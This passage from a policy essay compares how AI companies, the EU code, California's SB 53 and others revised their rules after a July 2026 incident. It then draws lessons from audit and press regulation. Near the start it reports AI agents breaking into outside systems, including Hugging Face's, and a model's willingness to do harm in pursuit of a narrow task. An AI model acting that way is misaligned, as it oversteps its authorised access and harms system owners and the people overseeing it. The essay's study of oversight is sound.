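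The EU code can adapt a little without any new text, because the signatories' taskforce can agree on how to apply it. The taskforce can update its shared reading of a word such as "appropriate" much faster than the word itself can be replaced. But outsiders will find a change in interpretation harder to see than a change in the text.

### The test of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Everyone writing AI rules therefore had the same new evidence at about the same time. The next table gives response times in days from July 30. OpenAI knew about its own incident earlier, so its true response times may be up to four weeks longer.

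| Author | Response | Date in 2026 | Days | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Applies new monitoring whenever its Astra model uses tools | August 7 | 8 | Changed internal rule |
| OpenAI | Requires the monitoring in a main stage of training for its most capable models | August 18 | 19 | Changed internal rule |
| OpenAI | Announces a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework | August 18 | 19 | Statement |
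| Anthropic | Describes a month of changes to security and alignment work | August 31 | 32 | Changed practices |
| OpenAI | Publishes a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models | September 16 | 48 | New rule |
| Six companies | Sign the White House Accord | September 29 | 61 | New voluntary rule |
| OpenAI | Publishes protocols for outside assessors working inside the company | November 16 | 109 | New rule, for a pilot |
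| California | Sues OpenAI | November 16 | 109 | Enforcement of older laws |
| European Commission | Asks OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents | By November 24 | At most 117 | Information request |
| Anthropic | Pauses general release of new frontier models | November 30 | 123 | Company decision |
| Ditchley Foundation | Publishes the Dumfries House Principles | December 4 | 127 | New non-binding principles |

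The companies were the fastest. OpenAI's new monitoring checks every word fragment a model produces and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It adds about 20% to the computing power required. A committee of outsiders would have struggled to design such a system in 19 days, let alone judge whether the extra computing power was acceptable.

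But OpenAI was repairing its own mistake. It had not been running the monitoring on the model that escaped because, by Pachocki's account, it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI knew the technology best but still did not write the rule before it was needed.

The companies also mostly left their main safety frameworks unchanged. OpenAI announced on August 18 that its Preparedness Framework, much of it from December 2023, no longer suited the models it was building. Two weeks later, its *Path to Astra* still used that framework to rate Astra as the company's first "Critical" model for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no replacement among its publications from October 7 to November 9. The latest known version of Anthropic's framework is from July 8, three weeks before its disclosure, and Google DeepMind lists nothing newer than its April version.

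Where a company writes down a new safeguard matters, because SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for breaking its published framework. A safeguard that OpenAI has announced only in a blog post may not count as part of that framework, and the company could drop it later without publishing a reason. Monitoring that uses 20% more computing power will be an obvious safeguard to cut once public attention moves on.

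Some responses did produce lasting written rules. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published with six reports, sets out which kinds of misbehaviour the company will disclose. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives rules for settling disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and publishing results to four outside organisations, including METR, that assess its models on site. Anthropic's measures are at an earlier stage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models, one of them a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes to "formalize over time" several steps, including the release pause that Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic is pausing the release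 of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The EU code, which independent experts drafted, and the European standards did not change in response. This means little for the standards, because the ones in progress deal mainly with high-risk products such as hiring software. The EU code already required companies to assess the risks of large-scale cyber-attacks and loss of control, and to report serious incidents. These rules were broad enough to cover the new event, so the Commission could ask its questions without a quick revision.

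SB 53 fared worse. Its definition of a reportable loss of control requires a death or an injury, so it did not cover the break-in, and no known amendment closes the gap. The two texts differ here in breadth, and both would score equally poorly on the number of days to a revision.

One set of incidents isn't enough to show which rule-writers adapt best. OpenAI and Anthropic had to act because their own models were involved, and they faced investigators, journalists and anxious customers. A developer with no incident of its own might have changed nothing. The comparison does suggest that companies can change their working practices within weeks, while changes take longer to reach the public documents that outsiders can hold them to.

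### Binding an author who can rewrite the rule

Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that a ruler who is bound only to himself is not bound at all, because he can release himself whenever he likes. Critics of company frameworks make much the same objection. A promise to delay a dangerous model is most valuable when keeping it is hardest on the company, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to revise it. xAI removed thresholds that its product had already passed, and Anthropic dropped its main promise on risk because it expected the promise to become too burdensome in a race.

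The companies can reply that a rule nobody can change may stop protecting anyone. Anthropic's early policy required staff to use 1% of a model's computing power to draw out its abilities during tests, and to test early enough to leave a sixfold safety margin before the next threshold. The company later found that new research could make such specific methods outdated and that nobody could yet calculate the right margin. Staff who kept following the policy would not have learned whether the model was dangerous. Thresholds based on computing power go out of date in a similar way.

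The reply supports changing a rule's methods, such as the test or the size of a margin. It gives much less support to changing how much risk a company may impose. Anthropic's first revision mostly changed methods, while version 3.0 changed both the methods and the permitted risk.

The easiest remedy is to require companies to explain publicly why they change their frameworks, and the law already does this. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish an important change to its framework and a justification for it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has the same deadline. The EU code asks signatories to record how and why they updated their frameworks and to send the AI Office the new text within five business days. These duties let critics compare versions, but only after the company has made its decision.

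A notice period would give critics time to object before a change took effect. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so there may be no notice at all. A rule could let a company tighten a safeguard at once but make it wait, say, 60 days before loosening one. The company could still react to a break-in within weeks, as OpenAI did, but it couldn't quietly remove a threshold just before a release.

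A stronger check still is to let an industry write its own detailed rules but require an outside body's consent. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokers' body that Hassabis took as a model for AI, must file proposed rule changes with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission publishes them for comment and normally has 45 days to decide, or up to 240 in difficult cases. Some routine changes take effect immediately, but the commission can suspend them within 60 days.

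Anthropic has a partial version of this. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the risk anyway, both its board and its trust must approve the Risk Report. The trust is less independent than a regulator because Anthropic created it, and the company only has to consult it on changes to the policy itself. Anthropic also says it will try to avoid weakening its public safety goals merely because it can't reach them, but no outsider decides whether it has weakened them for that reason.

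Any system that treats loosening differently from tightening needs someone to decide which changes count as loosening. Companies tend to describe their revisions as clearer or more flexible, and several revisions loosened some rules while tightening others. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction, but it also cuts the guaranteed readership of unredacted reports from all regular staff to at least 200 people. If Anthropic decided which changes counted as loosening, a waiting period would rarely delay anything. An outside reviewer could split such a revision, letting the disclosure requirement take effect immediately and delaying the rest until the company had defended it.

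## Whose rules are accepted as legitimate

An outside check on companies' rules works only if people accept the outsider's right to reject those rules. Three groups might have to accept a rule: the firms that must follow it, the people it is meant to protect, and the elected government. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that good performance doesn't guarantee acceptance, so a rule can reduce risk and still lack legitimacy.

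The Commission, the member states and several leading developers accepted the EU code. Meta found it too demanding, while five members of the European Parliament found it too weak, so no revision could have satisfied both. Elected politicians can also disagree with each other, as when California's legislature passed SB 1047 and the governor vetoed it.

### Whom people trust to govern AI

Most Americans have little confidence in either companies or the government on AI, according to *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts that summer and autumn for the report.

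| Share who | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| Have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| Worry more that regulation won't go far enough than that it will go too far | 58% | 56% |

The last two rows are compatible. People can want the government to make rules and doubt that it will make good ones.

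In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked 3,128 US adults who should write the rules for AI companies (*Reward, Risk, and Regulation*, 2025). Slightly more than half chose the government, and about as many wanted the companies to write a shared set together; respondents could choose both. Only about one in six wanted each company to write its own, which is how frontier safety frameworks work. Asked who should test AI for safety, 72% chose independent experts, far more than chose the government or the companies.

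The British public is wary of leaving companies in charge. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK adults in late 2024. More than three-quarters thought it important that the government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, oversee AI safety, and 88% thought it important that public authorities be able to stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product.

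Trust in governments to regulate AI varies widely between countries. In the first half of 2025, Pew asked more than 28,000 people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. Across those countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country, 53% the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Trust in one's own country ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. Among Americans, 44% trusted their country and 47% did not. EU rules may therefore meet less suspicion abroad than US rules.

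Support for international rules is high too. In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries. About three-quarters wanted international laws on AI, roughly seven in ten wanted national regulation, and a similar share wanted government and industry to regulate together. People could support several options, so these figures show which ones they would accept, not which one they would prefer.

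The surveys also ask about institutions in general, and few respondents will have read an AI rule by any of them. An experiment can vary the author and keep everything else the same. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Christina Pan and colleagues showed US Facebook users decisions to remove or keep posts, and randomly attributed each decision to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants saw expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. If AI rules work the same way, an expert author would make a rule seem somewhat more legitimate, but many people would still reject it because they disliked what it required.

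### Voluntary programmes and support for law

Firms may adopt voluntary rules partly to persuade people that a law is unnecessary. In Stanford GSB (2019), a co-author of the best-known study of this tactic describes it as a way to tell citizens, activists and politicians that the industry is already solving the problem.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on American environmental policy with three groups that often demand regulation: voters, environmental activists and government officials. They found that learning about fairly modest voluntary programmes by firms made all three groups less keen on tougher government rules, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

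Later evidence is weaker or points the other way. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (2023) describes an attempt to replicate the result. The researchers found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than two points out of 100, and the drop was only marginally significant. In a related experiment on neonicotinoids, a class of insecticide, people thought companies were already fixing the problem. That belief was associated with less support for regulation, but another change in their beliefs was associated with more. Dana and Nadler (2019) ran two studies on practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs and found that a corporate announcement can increase support for a law, perhaps because it draws attention to the issue.

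The evidence that voluntary AI rules will reduce public support for legislation is therefore limited. If the original result holds for AI, the White House Accord probably had little effect, because several large developers did not sign it. An accord that covered every large developer would be a better test. Officials' support may matter more than voters', because a few dozen legislators can stop a bill, but the replication studied lay people and did not test the result for officials.

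### The unpublished review framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered officials to write a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful AI models. The framework would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials drafted the text, so it was strictly the work of outsiders, but the leading developers, unlike the public, had an early chance to influence it.

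*Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) cites a Politico report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in late July and submitted edits. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on August 4 that these companies had not yet seen the details. Both reports can be right if the companies commented on a draft and then waited for the final version. Nobody outside the process knows which edits the officials accepted, so outsiders cannot compare a company's request with the next draft, as critics of the EU code did.

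Officials went through the finished framework with invited companies that day. It is less clear how many smaller firms they shut out. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" among the attendees. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. Some small firms probably attended, while most had to rely on leaks.

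According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Their developers therefore avoid a review, but some told Nolan they feared customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* points out that companies that officials hadn't briefed might also decline to take part because they knew too little.

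The administration gave no real reason for the secrecy at first. The June order classifies the tests of a model's hacking ability and the threshold for review, but not the framework itself, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official told Axios that even if things were unclassified, the White House wouldn't necessarily "broadcast them to everyone".

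Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued on September 1 for the text of the rules, the names of participating companies and the legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The lawsuit first produced 132 pages, in which officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The government then agreed with Protect Democracy to look for key documents but declined to hand them over (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

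Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter of October 30. The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. The government argues that releasing the material could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cites a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and the confidentiality of its internal deliberations. Another 28 records identify "trusted partners" who get early access to a model, and the government says it drew those names from companies' confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

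National security is a good reason to hide the tests, since a developer or a foreign government could use them to make a dangerous model look harmless. It is a weaker reason to hide who decides, or what a company can do if it disagrees. The national security justification also seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August, although officials may have classified the document later. Even critics accept some secrecy. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) would withhold details that could help an attacker but publish the definitions and criteria.

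The critics came from across American politics. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) has 28 signatories, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The signatories accept that parts of the framework may need to stay secret but want its standards, requirements and structure made public. They also warn that sharing rules only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture. Five Democratic senators asked for clearer rules in August, and Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) calls for a public framework in statute. These groups and politicians may not represent the wider public, but their agreement is harder to dismiss because they disagree on most other questions about regulation.

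Some firms were more welcoming. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that just before the meeting, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote that the expected framework "could be an important step". But a company's cooperation here is poor evidence that it accepts the government's right to set the rules. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide, so companies had reason to join a voluntary scheme whatever they thought of it.

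### Two walkouts

People included in drafting rules can also decide that the process doesn't deserve their support. In February 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, brought companies and campaigners together to write a voluntary privacy code for commercial facial recognition. Nine privacy and consumer groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, left in June 2015.

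The groups wanted companies to get people's consent before using the technology to identify them. When industry resisted a general rule, the groups asked about an extreme case, in which a company identifies by name a stranger walking down a public street. The groups said they couldn't get agreement that consent was necessary even then, and they concluded that further talks wouldn't protect anyone.

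The NTIA replied that it was disappointed, that many participants wanted to continue, and that the process is strongest when everyone takes part. The remaining participants finished the recommendations in June 2016. They encourage companies to tell people about their use of facial recognition but don't require companies to get consent before identifying someone.

Illinois's elected legislature had already accepted the rule that industry rejected. Since 2008, the state has required companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face, and Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a case under that law. The campaigners lost little by leaving, because they could pursue state laws instead. Campaigners who stayed in the EU code talks had a harder choice, since the code would guide enforcement with or without them. Two of the nine groups, the Center for Democracy and Technology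 and the Consumer Federation of America, signed the letter about the White House framework 11 years later.

The second walkout was from the Partnership on AI, which large AI companies had set up themselves. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020. It supported dialogue in principle but had found no sign that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also thought that campaigners' role there was shrinking. And it wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which the Partnership was unlikely to support because its members included companies with an interest in the technology.

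The Partnership could answer that more than half of its members were non-profits and that its purpose was to develop shared practices, which takes time and doesn't require members to agree on bans. Its later work with the drafters of the EU code suggests that it kept some influence. But a non-profit majority doesn't help much if the companies can ignore the result. Both walkouts were about what participation had achieved, while the hosts defended their processes mainly by pointing to who was welcome. The Vietnamese firms that felt heard in Malesky and Taussig's experiment had changed almost nothing, but they weren't trying to restrain anyone else.

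### Auditors after Enron

A profession can lose the right to write its own rules after a scandal. For more than 60 years, American accountants wrote the standards for company audits through their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Audit firms also reviewed one another. Weeks after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, Deloitte published a favourable review of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, although the review didn't cover the Enron audit.

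After a second huge fraud, at the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. For listed companies, the act gave both jobs to a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's five members, at most two of whom may be certified public accountants, and must approve the board's standards.

The board now wrote the standards, but in April 2003 it adopted the profession's existing ones as an interim measure, and it left many of them in place for two decades. Inspections changed much faster, as the board's own staff began inspecting the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Better audits after 2003 therefore can't be credited simply to the change in who wrote the standards.

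*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not. All foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States must follow the board's standards, but some countries, including China, kept its inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Both groups were subject to the same rules from the same board, so the threat of inspection is the most likely explanation, although countries that admit foreign inspectors may differ in other ways.

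Investors also seem to have accepted the inspection regime. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* that share prices responded more strongly to companies' unexpected earnings once the regime covered their auditors. This response measures acceptance by people with money at stake, and it is harder to fake than a survey answer.

An independent inspector can leave customers less informed if it publishes less than the profession did. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2010) found in *Auditing the Auditors* that companies had used the profession's old reviews when choosing an auditor but made little use of the board's inspection reports. The law keeps the board's criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

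The board had taken over rule-writing from the audit profession, but companies still protested against its 2004 standard on auditing their financial controls, which was detailed and expensive to follow. In 2007 the board replaced it with a shorter standard that left more to auditors' judgement.

### Newspapers and two regulators

British newspapers faced a similar scandal and kept control of their rules. Reporters at the *News of the World* had illegally listened to the voicemail of celebrities, politicians and crime victims. In 2009 the Press Complaints Commission, the industry's own body, reported finding no evidence that the practice was continuing. It withdrew the report in 2011, when the scale of the hacking became clear and the paper closed.

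A public inquiry under the judge Brian Leveson recommended in 2012 that the press should still regulate itself, but through a body independent of publishers, with an official recogniser to check its independence and effectiveness. The three main parties agreed on a Royal Charter to set up the recogniser, and campaigners for victims of press misconduct supported it. Most large publishers did not support it, arguing that a regulator with official approval would give politicians a way to influence the press.

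| | IPSO | Impress |
|---|---|---|
| Began work | 2014, founded by publishers | Recognised in 2016 |
| Official recognition | Has never sought it | Yes |
| Members | Most national newspapers | Mainly small and local publishers |
| Who writes the code | A committee on which editors have a majority | Impress, after consulting publishers and the public |

The *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* joined neither the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) nor Impress. IPSO can fine a newspaper up to £1 million but didn't fine one in its first ten years. Impress was an independent body, but most of its early money came from a family charity of Max Mosley, who had won a privacy case against the *News of the World*, and publishers used this to question its neutrality.

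Parliament had planned to press publishers to join a recognised regulator. Under section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, a newspaper that stayed outside one could have had to pay both sides' legal costs in a libel or privacy case, even if it won. Ministers never brought the section into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024. Impress met the official test of independence, but the publishers it was designed for never accepted it.

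Auditors had no such choice, because a firm can't audit a listed American company without registering with the PCAOB. The press also had a stronger argument against state involvement than auditors or AI developers have, because newspapers report on the politicians who would set the terms. The EU code lies between these two cases, because developers can refuse to sign it but are still bound by the AI Act.
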